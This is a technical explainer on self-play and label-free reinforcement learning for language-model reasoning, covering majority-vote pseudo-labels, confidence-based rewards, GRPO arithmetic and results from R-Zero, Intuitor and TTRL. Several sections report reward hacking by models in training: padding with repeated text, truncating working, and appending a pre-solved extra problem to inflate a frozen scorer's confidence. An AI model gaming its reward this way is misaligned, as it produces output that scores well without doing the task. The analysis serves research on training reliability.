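# Stopping criteria for self-play reasoning without an external check

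## How self-play reasoning works when nothing checks the answer

Self-play trains a machine-learning system on contests or tasks that the system generates itself. It became well known through game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, where the rules determine who has won. In 2025 several research groups applied self-play to large language models and to reasoning problems in mathematics and programming. The model writes problems and attempts them, a training program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The method is attractive because nobody has to write the problems or the answers.

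The rules of a board game determine who won, but a mathematics problem that a model has just made up comes with no way to check the answer. Some designs add an external oracle, which is a source of correctness outside the model, such as an answer key, a program run or a proof checker. Without an oracle, the reward must come from the model's own outputs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026; RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) calls such rewards intrinsic and divides them into rewards for the model's certainty and rewards for agreement among its answers. Either kind can be high when the answer is wrong, so training can reward a model for being confidently mistaken. The open problem is whether the same internal signals can show when to stop relying on them.

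### The loop

A round of self-play starts with a proposer, which writes a problem. A solver then samples a group of rollouts, which are separate attempts at the problem, each with a chain of thought (the written reasoning) and a final answer. The training program computes a reward for each rollout and another for the proposer. The proposer's reward usually depends on how hard the solver found the problem, because a solver learns little from problems it always or never gets right. The learning algorithm then updates both roles, which may be played by one model or by two copies of it. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts the verifier, whatever produces the feedback on solutions, as a separate role, and most of what matters here depends on who or what fills it.

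*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter to check answers. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program returns. In the simplest kind, the model as proposer writes a program and an input, Python runs the program and records the output, and the model as solver has to predict that output. Other tasks ask for a missing input or for the program itself. A correct answer earns the solver 1. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if no rollout solves the problem. The model chooses the program, but Python determines the output, so the solver gains no reward from being confident in a wrong answer.

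Most reasoning problems offer nothing to run. An algebra word problem about ticket prices has a right answer, but no interpreter will produce it from the text. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, considered having the proposer supply a solution along with each problem and decided against it: both roles come from the same pretrained model, and in their experiments share the same weights, so there is no reason to trust the proposer over the solver. They used the majority-vote reward instead. For *N* rollouts with final answers y₁ to y_N, let y_maj be the most frequent answer. Then

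reward of rollout *i* = 1 if yᵢ = y_maj, otherwise 0.

Training treats the solver's most frequent answer as correct, although nobody has checked it. This answer is called a pseudo-label. Calling it the "majority" answer is imprecise, because it can win with well under half the votes. The proposer gets a reward of 1 when some of the solver's answers agree and others differ, and 0 when the answers are all the same or all different. Chen and colleagues used four rollouts per problem.

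This did improve a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79.1% to 94.8%, and on a test of linear equations from 44.0% to 60.0%. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

A control run that rewarded the solver only for formatting its answer correctly reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on algebra. The vote therefore accounts for most of the gain on multiplication, but less than five of the sixteen points gained on algebra.

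Chen and colleagues also ran a coding version, in which the proposer writes five test cases and the solver's reward is the share its program passes. This version runs code, as *Absolute Zero* does, but its check is weaker because the model writes the expected outputs itself, while in *Absolute Zero* the interpreter produced them.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a vote among the model's own answers in place of an external check, for mathematics problems that the model invents. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as the first "ungrounded" self-play approach and Absolute Zero as a grounded one, which is a fair summary of the difference.

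### From rewards to an update

R-Zero trains both roles with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares the rollouts in a group with one another and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) in that rollout, and a negative advantage lowers it. A limit on step size and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model restrain each update.

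Suppose a solver makes eight attempts at a problem whose correct answer is 15. Five attempts give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. When the vote determines the rewards, they have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. The table compares this result with the ground-truth reward, which is 1 if an answer matches a trusted reference and 0 otherwise.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward by vote | Advantage by vote | Ground-truth reward | Advantage under ground truth |
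|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training on the vote pushes the solver towards 12 and away from 15. Only the stray 9 gets the same reward under both schemes. As *OR Else* (2026) points out for GRPO in general, the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Here, dividing by seven instead of eight gives +0.72 and −1.21, which leaves the signs unchanged.

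Each rollout's advantage depends on the vote share. If a fraction *p* of the group gives the winning answer, each rollout with that answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and every other rollout has −√(p/(1 − p)). The fewer rollouts that disagree with the winning answer, the larger the penalty for each. One correct rollout against seven identical wrong ones gets −2.65, where the ground-truth reward would have given it +2.65. Once all eight agree, the standard deviation and every advantage are zero, so the problem provides no further training signal in either direction. He et al. use "sharpening" for the general tendency of probability to move towards the answers that the model already prefers.

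### What R-Zero's proposer looks for

R-Zero starts from two copies of one base model, which Huang and colleagues call the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger trains for five steps while the Solver stays fixed. The Challenger then writes 8,000 candidate problems, and the Solver answers each ten times. A problem enters the training set if three to seven of the ten answers match the most frequent one, which becomes its pseudo-label, so a label can be used even when seven of the ten answers disagree with it. The Solver then trains for fifteen steps, with five new rollouts per problem scored against the stored label, and the cycle repeats. R-Zero therefore fixes each label before generating the rollouts it rewards, whereas Chen and colleagues' version determines the label by a vote among the same rollouts it rewards.

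The proposer's reward for a problem is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

where *p* is the share of the solver's ten answers that agree with the majority. (Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch.) The reward is 1 when half the answers agree, 0.6 at three or seven out of ten, 0.2 at nine and nothing at ten.

The justification for favouring problems with p near 1/2 comes from work on how reinforcement learners use easy and hard tasks. With an answer key, p is the solver's success rate, and the optimal solver is one that gets the answer right. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions of the current solver and an optimal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a constant that controls how strongly training favours variety. This lower bound is largest at p = 1/2, so problems at that point should leave the most to learn. When a vote replaces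 the answer key, p is only the rate of agreement, and the "optimal" solver is one that reproduces the pseudo-labels. The bound still shows that there is a lot to change, but not that the change is an improvement.

A narrow vote is also a poor guide to the truth. When ten answers out of ten agree, the label is usually at its most trustworthy, but the proposer gets no reward. At five out of ten, the proposer gets the maximum reward, even though a slightly different sample could have changed the most common answer. The reward falls again below one half, so the narrowest votes don't get the highest reward, but the rule still leads the proposer away from problems with a clear vote. It also gives the same reward for a problem that the solver gets right half the time as for one on which it makes the same mistake half the time. Absolute Zero's proposer would get no reward for the second problem if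 no rollout found the right answer.

### How often the pseudo-labels are right

Huang and colleagues measured label accuracy, the share of problems whose pseudo-label is correct, on Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model. They took 200 problems from the proposer after each of the first three rounds and had OpenAI's GPT-4o annotate them, assuming it made no mistakes. In a second analysis, they used reference answers from Google's Gemini. They also tried a version of R-Zero in which a single model both proposes and solves the problems.

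| Solver training steps | GPT-4o as annotator | Gemini as annotator | Gemini, one model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 30 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 45 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 60 | not reported | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The two annotators differ by 8 to 14 points at the same step, so the absolute level is uncertain, though the direction is clear. By the third round, between a third and a half of the problems had a wrong label. Results were worse at every step when the roles shared one model, which Huang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence from a common bias.

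The paper attributes the decline mainly to harder problems. The solver from step 15 scored 59.0% on the first set of problems and 47.0% on the third, so the proposer was writing harder ones. But every round used the same filter, which kept problems where three to seven of ten answers matched, and the labels that passed it were correct less and less often. A rule that treats a given level of agreement as a fixed chance of being correct would have failed here, even though the level of agreement had not changed.

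A larger solver did not help much either. At step 15, 70.6% of the labels were correct with a solver of 0.6 billion parameters, 69.4% with 1.7 billion and 71.0% with 4 billion. By step 60, all three had fallen to between 42% and 46%. This is roughly what one would expect if the proposer adapts to its solver and keeps finding problems on which that solver's answers disagree.

The model still improved at first. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base had gained an average of 6.49 points across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 3.85 for Absolute Zero. Absolute Zero trains on code, so the comparison is uneven, but the gain shows that training can help even when some labels are wrong. The gains did not last, and *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also found that R-Zero typically levels off or declines after three rounds.

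### What goes unchecked, and what can stop

The final answer, the chain of thought, or both can go unchecked in a rollout. Absolute Zero checks the answer but not the reasoning, while R-Zero and the word-problem version of Self-Questioning Language Models check neither. Huang and colleagues use a form of GRPO that gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a faulty step becomes more likely whenever the rollout's final answer is rewarded.

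In an example from Chen and colleagues, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after twenty training steps. The solver worked out 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235, when the true value is about 235.69. If most of a group dropped the fraction, 235 would become the pseudo-label and a rollout that kept the fraction would be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues concede that, without outside help, the method cannot correct a model that keeps converging on a wrong but self-consistent solution. The method also has no safeguard against unreasonable questions, and a vote will produce a label even for a question that has no answer. Later designs add roles, such as the judge in *J-Zero* (2026), but a judge is an external check only if its verdicts rest on something other than the model in training.

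"Stopping" can mean three things in a self-play loop. The smallest is ending one line of reasoning, with the solver either giving an answer or abandoning the attempt. This happens during a rollout, before there is any reward. Chen and colleagues cap the rollout's length at 1,024 tokens for arithmetic and 3,072 for algebra.

Training can also withhold the reward on a problem by using a gate, a rule that decides which problems or rollouts may be trained on. R-Zero's filter is a gate. Removing it lowered the four-billion-parameter model's average from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 on general reasoning, so the filter helps. But it would have admitted the problem with five of eight votes for 12, because 62.5% agreement falls inside its band. A gate that required 75% agreement would have excluded that problem, along with many of the hard problems the proposer is meant to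 find.

The last sense of stopping is to halt the whole run. Halting cannot undo earlier updates, though it can be combined with a return to a saved copy of the model. The published results already depend on a choice of this kind. Chen and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached within 100 training steps, and identifying that step requires an answer key.

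## Confidence as a reward

The training program computes a confidence reward from the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. This takes only one rollout, whereas a vote needs several rollouts with final answers that a program can compare. A confidence reward can therefore score text that has no short final answer, and it covers the chain of thought as well as the answer. The experiments below use problems written by people and leave the answer keys out of the confidence rewards, so they test the solver in a self-play loop but not the proposer.

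### Four measures of confidence

At position *t* in a rollout of *n* tokens, the model gives a probability pₜ(v) to every token *v* in its vocabulary, then samples one, yₜ. He et al. collect the formulas researchers have used to turn these probabilities into a reward. The table gives the main ones, all of which rise with confidence.

| Reward | Used in | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
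| Self-certainty | Intuitor | (1/n) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | How far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, on average |
| Negative token-level entropy | RENT, EM-RL | −(1/n) Σₜ H(pₜ) | How concentrated the next-token probabilities are, on average |
| Average log-probability | EM-RL | (1/n) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | How likely the sampled tokens were, on average |
| Sequence probability | RLSC | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | How likely the whole rollout was |

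U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. H is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. The average log-probability is the log-probability of the whole sequence divided by its length.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. Written out, self-certainty is

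−(1/nV) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v)).

Self-certainty averages logarithms over the entire vocabulary, so it depends heavily on how low the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. At one position their probabilities are 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001, and at another they are 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03. Most people would say that the model is more certain at the second position, and entropy is lower there (0.40 against 0.71, using natural logarithms). But self-certainty is higher at the first position (2.42 against 1.27), where the model is split almost evenly between two tokens.

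Neither measure depends on which token the model then samples at that position, whereas sampling an unlikely token lowers both the average log-probability and the sequence probability.

GRPO scores each rollout against its group, so the most confident of eight wrong rollouts still gets a positive advantage. Small differences in confidence also keep producing updates after all the answers agree, whereas a reward based on voting would stop producing them.

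### The early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with seven rollouts per problem. The table compares Intuitor with GRPO trained on the answer key. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH500 contains competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests code generation.

| Test | Before training | Intuitor | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
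| MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |

A control run with random rewards severely degraded the same model, so the confidence signal contributed something. The gain on code also depended on the penalty for drifting from the original model. Without that penalty, Intuitor scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below the untrained model.

The gains in mathematics came very early. After ten steps the model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly better than at the end of the run. Ten steps is little time to learn mathematics, so a good part of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers properly. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results that support this explanation. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 72.4% of MATH500 but only 27.8% of GSM8K, which is much easier, so something other than mathematical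 ability was probably limiting its GSM8K score. Training on self-certainty raised that score to 80.7%, while the MATH500 score rose by about eight points.

Models that already follow instructions have less of this to gain. In *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Its average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 33.2% before training. This rose to 34.8% with Intuitor, 35.7% with an entropy reward, 38.1% with the majority vote and 38.3% with the answer key.

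Zhao and colleagues also tried using confidence as a warm-up. A model trained for one epoch (a full pass through the training problems) with Intuitor and then one with the answer key scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two epochs with the answer key. Averaging the two kinds of advantage throughout training did slightly worse than the answer key alone. Confidence seems more useful here as a brief first stage than as a permanent part of the reward, though this is a single comparison on a small model.

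### Confidence and calibration

A model has some confidence in each output, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches its accuracy over many outputs. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of those answers are correct. A model that is nearly always right can be both highly confident and well calibrated.

Sharpening can raise accuracy while worsening calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3 on some class of problems, so the first is correct 70% of the time and the second 30%. A sampled answer is then correct 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If training moves all the probability to the first answer, accuracy rises to 70% but confidence rises to 100%, leaving the model overconfident by 30 points. Before training, a gate could have held back these problems because the model's confidence was low. After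 training, the gate can't use confidence to distinguish them from problems the model always gets right.

For confidence to work as a reward in GRPO, it has to be higher in the correct attempts at each problem than in the wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a model could be properly less confident on hard problems than on easy ones while its confidence had no relation to which of its eight attempts at a problem were right.

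Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty on MATH500 rose after training, both in the model trained with Intuitor and in the one trained with the answer key. They used a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether correct responses tend to have higher scores than incorrect ones, and found the clearest separation in the Intuitor model. This is encouraging, but the test compares only how responses rank. Self-certainty is not a probability, and adding the same amount to every score would leave the test unchanged, so the result doesn't show whether calibration improved. The test also pools responses to different problems, so some of the separation may come from easy problems scoring higher than hard ones.

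He et al. use a measure closer to what GRPO uses, called label accuracy. It is the share of problems for which the rollout with the highest confidence reward has the correct answer. With 16 or more rollouts per problem, label accuracy fell quickly under the entropy, log-probability and sequence-probability rewards. The highest-confidence answer was correct less often even though the reward was pushing the model's confidence up. This is a move towards overconfidence, although label accuracy alone doesn't show how large it is. Huang et al. argue that the danger is greatest when a model reasons poorly, because its confidence is then a worse guide to correctness and the reward strengthens flawed reasoning.

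### Raising the score without better reasoning

The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so it falls as a rollout gets longer. At 0.95 per token, a 20-token rollout has a probability of about 0.36 and a 100-token rollout about 0.006. The longer rollout would need about 0.99 per token to match the shorter one. If sequence probability is the reward, a model in this example can raise its reward about sixtyfold by leaving out its working, whether or not the answer is right.

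GRPO's normalisation makes this worse. If one short rollout in a group of eight scores 0.36 and the other seven score 0.006, the short one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct rollout would get under the ground-truth reward.

Taking the logarithm doesn't remove the bias, since the two rollouts then score about −1.0 and −5.1. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the raw log-probability, response length and accuracy both dropped sharply.

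Dividing by length removes the penalty on long rollouts but makes padding worthwhile. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5. The model then adds 300 tokens of a repeated phrase, each with an entropy of 0.01. The average over all 400 tokens is about 0.13, so the reward has improved from −0.5 to −0.13 and the solution is exactly what it was. Repetition is an easy way to do this because earlier copies of the phrase make the next copy predictable. (A sum of entropies would have the opposite bias, since an extra token can never reduce it. Zhao and colleagues describe EM-RL's reward as a sum, while He and colleagues use an average.)

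Zhao and colleagues saw this happen with an entropy reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already produced a lot of repetitive text, ended up printing the same character whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B did better at first and reached roughly the same peak accuracy as with Intuitor, but over two epochs its accuracy declined steadily and its responses tended to get longer.

Length normalisation would probably reduce the bias of sequence probability towards short answers, as He and colleagues suggest, but the average log-probability is already a length-normalised version of that reward, and it led to repetition in their experiments. When Zhao and colleagues used the average log-probability to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, training soon became unstable as the responses grew too long. RLSF, which He and colleagues also survey, scores only the answer tokens, using the gap in probability between the most likely token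 and the second most likely. Padding in the chain of thought would therefore not affect the average directly, but a confident wrong answer would still earn a high reward.

Self-certainty is also an average over positions, so predictable filler can raise it. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found it less biased towards long text than entropy, and their comparison with the entropy reward supports this. When they trained a model to maximise self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Training was more stable with Intuitor, which uses self-certainty only to weight each rollout relative to others in the same group.

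Zhao and colleagues report that, on incomplete or confusing questions, a model can become more confident in writing text that resembles another problem than in answering the one it was given. They find that this usually does little damage and that models recover once training resumes on cleaner data. The failure is especially relevant to self-play because a self-play loop has no separate supply of clean data, and an unchecked proposer can produce many defective questions.

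### Five rewards on the same model

He and colleagues compared the four confidence rewards with the majority-vote reward on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained on DAPO-17k, which has about 17,000 math problems, and tuned the settings separately for each reward. By default, each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each, so one epoch took roughly 270 steps. They tested the models on competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with 32 attempts at each problem.

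| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one epoch |
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse within one epoch |
| Sequence probability | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Repetitive text lowered the average entropy |
| Average log-probability | Repetitive text raised the average |

Self-certainty and the majority vote degraded most slowly and kept the highest label accuracy. He et al. think self-certainty pushes less hard towards the most likely tokens because it measures distance from a uniform distribution. The majority vote judges whole answers, so it doesn't directly reward predictable tokens.

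The tuning runs make self-certainty's stability look less impressive. Training with self-certainty was almost unaffected by the number of rollouts, whereas training with the other confidence rewards collapsed early at 16 or more. But self-certainty also produced no significant improvement across those settings. Some of its apparent safety may come from changing the model slowly, which also slows any damage.

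Tuning delayed the failures of the other confidence rewards but did not prevent them. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes rollouts more varied, delayed collapse under all three. So did larger mini-batches, which keep the rollouts closer to the model being updated. The drift penalty made little difference. The comparison covers one small model and one dataset, so it is better evidence of how each reward fails than of when a larger model would fail.

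### One problem at a time

To test whether confidence training corrects mistakes or only strengthens answers the model already favours, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH500, since an average over thousands of problems can't show the difference. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight rollouts at a time and the average log-probability as the reward. They tracked whether the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next token, was correct.

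In 22 of the 25 runs, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

The model could already produce correct answers to the two problems that training corrected. Its greedy answer was wrong at the start, but the highest-reward rollout was usually correct, and training moved the greedy answer towards it. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward rollout alternated between correct and incorrect answers. On two other problems, the highest-reward rollout was almost always wrong, and the model became steadily more confident in its mistake.

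The net gain was one correct answer out of 25. Confidence can correct an error when the model's most confident attempts are better than its default answer. The reward can't be used to identify the problems where this holds, and He and colleagues could identify them because they had the answers.

### Scoring with a frozen or a current model

The training program can compute confidence with the current model or with a frozen copy from before training. Zhao and colleagues found that the frozen copy was less safe, even though the model in training can't change it. When the frozen copy scored the responses, the model learned by about step 100 to add a second problem, already solved, after its answer. The frozen copy assigned very high confidence to this extra text, which raised the reward. Responses suddenly became much longer, and validation accuracy collapsed.

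In a run that used the current model as scorer, training stayed stable for 150 steps, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in training rewards. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a scorer that changes with the model prevents such exploitation.

The explanation is partly plausible. The model can exploit a trick that works on a frozen scorer for the rest of the run, while the same trick may stop working if the scorer changes. But a changing scorer becomes more confident in whatever training has rewarded, so the score for a bad habit can also rise as the model repeats it.

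Something similar happened when Zhao and colleagues first tried training a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. Even before training, the model would solve the problem and then start on an unrelated one. Training it with the current model's self-certainty as the reward made this worse. Zhao and colleagues stopped the collapse by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more rollouts. In a separate test with a learning rate three times as high, performance rose briefly and then fell. The prompt for the 3B model had explicitly told it to stop after giving its answer.

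The stable runs were also short. The main Intuitor runs lasted between 50 and 117 steps. The comparison of scorers used 224 rollouts per update instead of the 896 in the main 3B run, so 150 steps of the comparison used about as many rollouts as 38 steps of that run. The frozen scorer failed first, but the experiment was too short to show that the current scorer is safe.

Gupta and Joshi, citing He and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, report that self-certainty scored by the current model collapsed in longer runs. He and colleagues offer weaker support than this suggests, since their comparison found only a slow decline within one epoch. They also extended training with their most stable settings and saw a collapse at around 1,000 steps, but they describe that run while discussing majority voting and don't name self-certainty as its reward. Zhang and colleagues offer more direct support,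 because they include self-certainty among the rewards that frequently lead to collapse. They describe models that concentrate probability on a few tokens and repeat them to maximise the score.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is a scorer between the two extremes, a "teacher" that is a moving average of recent versions of the model. The teacher follows the model quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so a sudden change in the model's behaviour has little immediate effect on the reward. It answers each problem several times and uses its most frequent answer as the pseudo-label, rather than scoring confidence.

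## Agreement among answers as a reward

Unlike a confidence reward, a majority-vote reward does not depend on the model's confidence in each token. It rewards the correct answer when that is the model's single most likely answer. A correct answer that appears in 20% of the rollouts wins if the wrong answers are widely scattered, but one that appears in 40% loses if another 45% of the rollouts give the same wrong answer.

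### The margin

Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, put a number on this condition. Let p(a) be the probability that a rollout ends in answer *a*. The margin Δ is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. If Δ is positive, then with K possible answers and G independent rollouts,

chance of a wrong pseudo-label ≤ (K − 1) exp(−GΔ²/2).

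The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent quantities strays from its expected value. Each rollout changes the correct answer's lead over a given wrong answer by +1, −1 or 0, and the lead grows by at least Δ per rollout on average. The probability that the lead is zero or negative after G rollouts is therefore at most exp(−GΔ²/2). Summing over the K − 1 wrong answers gives the bound.

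The bound is loose. If there are only two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.7, the bound on the chance of a wrong label with eight rollouts is 53%, while the true chance is about 13% if a coin toss settles ties. With 64 rollouts the bound drops to 0.6%. Small margins require many more rollouts because the bound depends on the square of the margin. With three possible answers and a margin of 0.05, it takes nearly 3,000 rollouts for the bound to fall below 5%. Self-Questioning Language Models uses four rollouts, and R-Zero labels its problems with ten.

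Vakada and colleagues state the bound for positive margins, but the same argument covers negative ones. If a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one by *d*, the correct answer must at least tie with it to become the label, which happens with probability at most exp(−Gd²/2). More rollouts therefore make the wrong label more likely. For example, a model might give one wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35, and many other answers with the remaining 0.25. The wrong answer then beats the right one about 56% of the time with eight rollouts, 68% with 64 and 97% with 1,024, counting a tie as half a win.

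He et al. measured how vote accuracy changes with the number of samples on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 33.2% with two samples to 50.8% with 1,024. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it peaked at 38.4% with 32 samples and then fell to 37.3%. That drop is only about a third of one problem, so it is weak evidence of a real decline, but a few problems with small negative margins would produce this pattern.

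A large vote reliably estimates the model's most common answer. The training program can also measure that answer's lead over the runner-up, but it can't determine the sign of the margin, because that depends on which answer is correct.

### What one update does to the majority

He and colleagues start from the usual objective for training with a drift penalty: maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each rollout by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that everything sums to one. With the majority-vote reward, every rollout that ends in the majority answer gets a factor of e^(1/β) and every other rollout a factor of 1. If *p* is the total probability of the majority answer before the update and *p′* its probability afterwards,

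p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

So an ideal update, one that trains all the way to the optimum while the label stays fixed, multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The updated model then becomes the reference for the next update. Here is the problem from above with β = 1, assuming that the wrong answer wins each vote:

| Ideal updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | All other answers |
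|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. If the right answer had started at 0.40 and the wrong one at 0.35, the right answer would have reached 0.93 just as fast. He and colleagues sketch a similar argument for confidence rewards that rise with the probability of the rollout. Their argument does not cover self-certainty, because an unlikely rollout can also score highly on that measure.

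### Does the majority have to reach 100%?

In their theorem, He and colleagues assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. They conclude that this probability converges to 1 and that its distance from 1 is multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step. With β = 1, each step would reduce that distance by 63%.

The conclusion doesn't follow from those assumptions. A real update moves only part of the way to the ideal one, so the ideal update sets an upper limit on how much the probability rises but doesn't guarantee a minimum. The probability could go from 0.40 to 0.50, then 0.55, then 0.575, with each rise half the size of the one before. Every rise would stay within the upper limit, and the probability would keep rising forever without reaching 0.60.

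The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the ideal. This is enough for convergence to 1, but once the remainder is small, each step multiplies it by about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), which equals e^(−1/β) only if η = 1. With β = 1 and updates that cover 1% of the distance, each step removes about 0.6% of the remainder, compared with 63% when updates cover the full distance.

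A training step isn't guaranteed to move *p*, the probability of the majority answer, a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1. In the simplest model, one adjustable number controls *p*, and each step of plain gradient ascent on the vote reward changes *p* by an amount proportional to p²(1 − p)². Near 1, the steps shrink faster than the remaining distance, so that distance falls roughly as one over the number of steps. The probability still converges to 1, but more slowly than any geometric rate.

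He and colleagues trained on four single problems, with 1,024 rollouts at a time, and their measurements look better than this toy case. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability and reached 98.5% to 99.8% by step 50. On one problem, the probability of the other answers fell from 4.6% to 0.2% over the last 25 steps, or about 12% per step, which is close to geometric. So the convergence seems real, but the stated rate describes an idealised case.

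Practical training also differs from the theorem in two ways. First, an ordinary drift penalty compares the model with a fixed earlier copy, whereas the theorem resets the reference at every step. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the probability of the wrong answer in the example would settle at 0.64. Second, β in practice is far too small for a fixed reference to help. He and colleagues tried 0.005, for which e^(1/β) is e²⁰⁰, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Their default runs have no penalty.

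The other difference is the number of rollouts. The majority never changed with 1,024 rollouts, but with the usual eight, the right answer in the example would beat the wrong one in about 44% of the early votes. Chance could therefore still decide which answer prevails, even though the wrong one starts with a narrow lead.

The theorem also treats each problem in isolation. If the model converged to its initial majority answer on every problem, its final accuracy would equal that of its initial vote. A vote usually does better than a single rollout, so accuracy would rise and then level off. Such sharpening can explain early gains and errors that become permanent, but not why some models in experiments have ended up more accurate than their initial vote and others less accurate than when they began.

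### Training on the test problems

Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in 2025. It uses the majority-vote reward to train a model on the test problems themselves, without their answers. Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

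These figures are compatible because most wrong answers differ from the label even when the label is also wrong, so they correctly get a reward of 0. Suppose two of 16 rollouts share a wrong answer, which becomes the label, and the other 14 are wrong in 14 different ways. Then 14 of the 16 rewards are still correct. If TTRL's two figures cover the same set of rollouts, about 87% of the rewards on the mislabelled problems must have been correct.

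Reward accuracy overstates the quality of the training signal, though. With an answer key, all 16 rollouts would get a reward of 0 and GRPO would make no update. With the vote, the two matching rollouts each get an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so training reinforces only a wrong answer.

The 92% also depends on the wrong answers being scattered, and training removes the scatter. When the label is wrong, only rollouts that give neither the label nor the right answer are rewarded correctly. In the example with β = 1, their share falls from 25% to 15%, 7% and 3%, so the same wrong label does more damage as training continues.

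He and colleagues ran TTRL on AIME 2024 for 100 epochs and got more than sharpening alone would give.

| Model | Original model, vote of 1,024 samples | After TTRL, average single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

On some problems, training must have replaced a wrong majority answer with the right one, most likely because what the model learned on other problems helped. This result calls for caution because there were only 30 problems, and Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the training data for Qwen2.5-Math models already included AIME 2024 and MATH-500. A model that partly remembers the answers already favors correct ones unusually often, so training that reinforces its preferences works better than it otherwise would.

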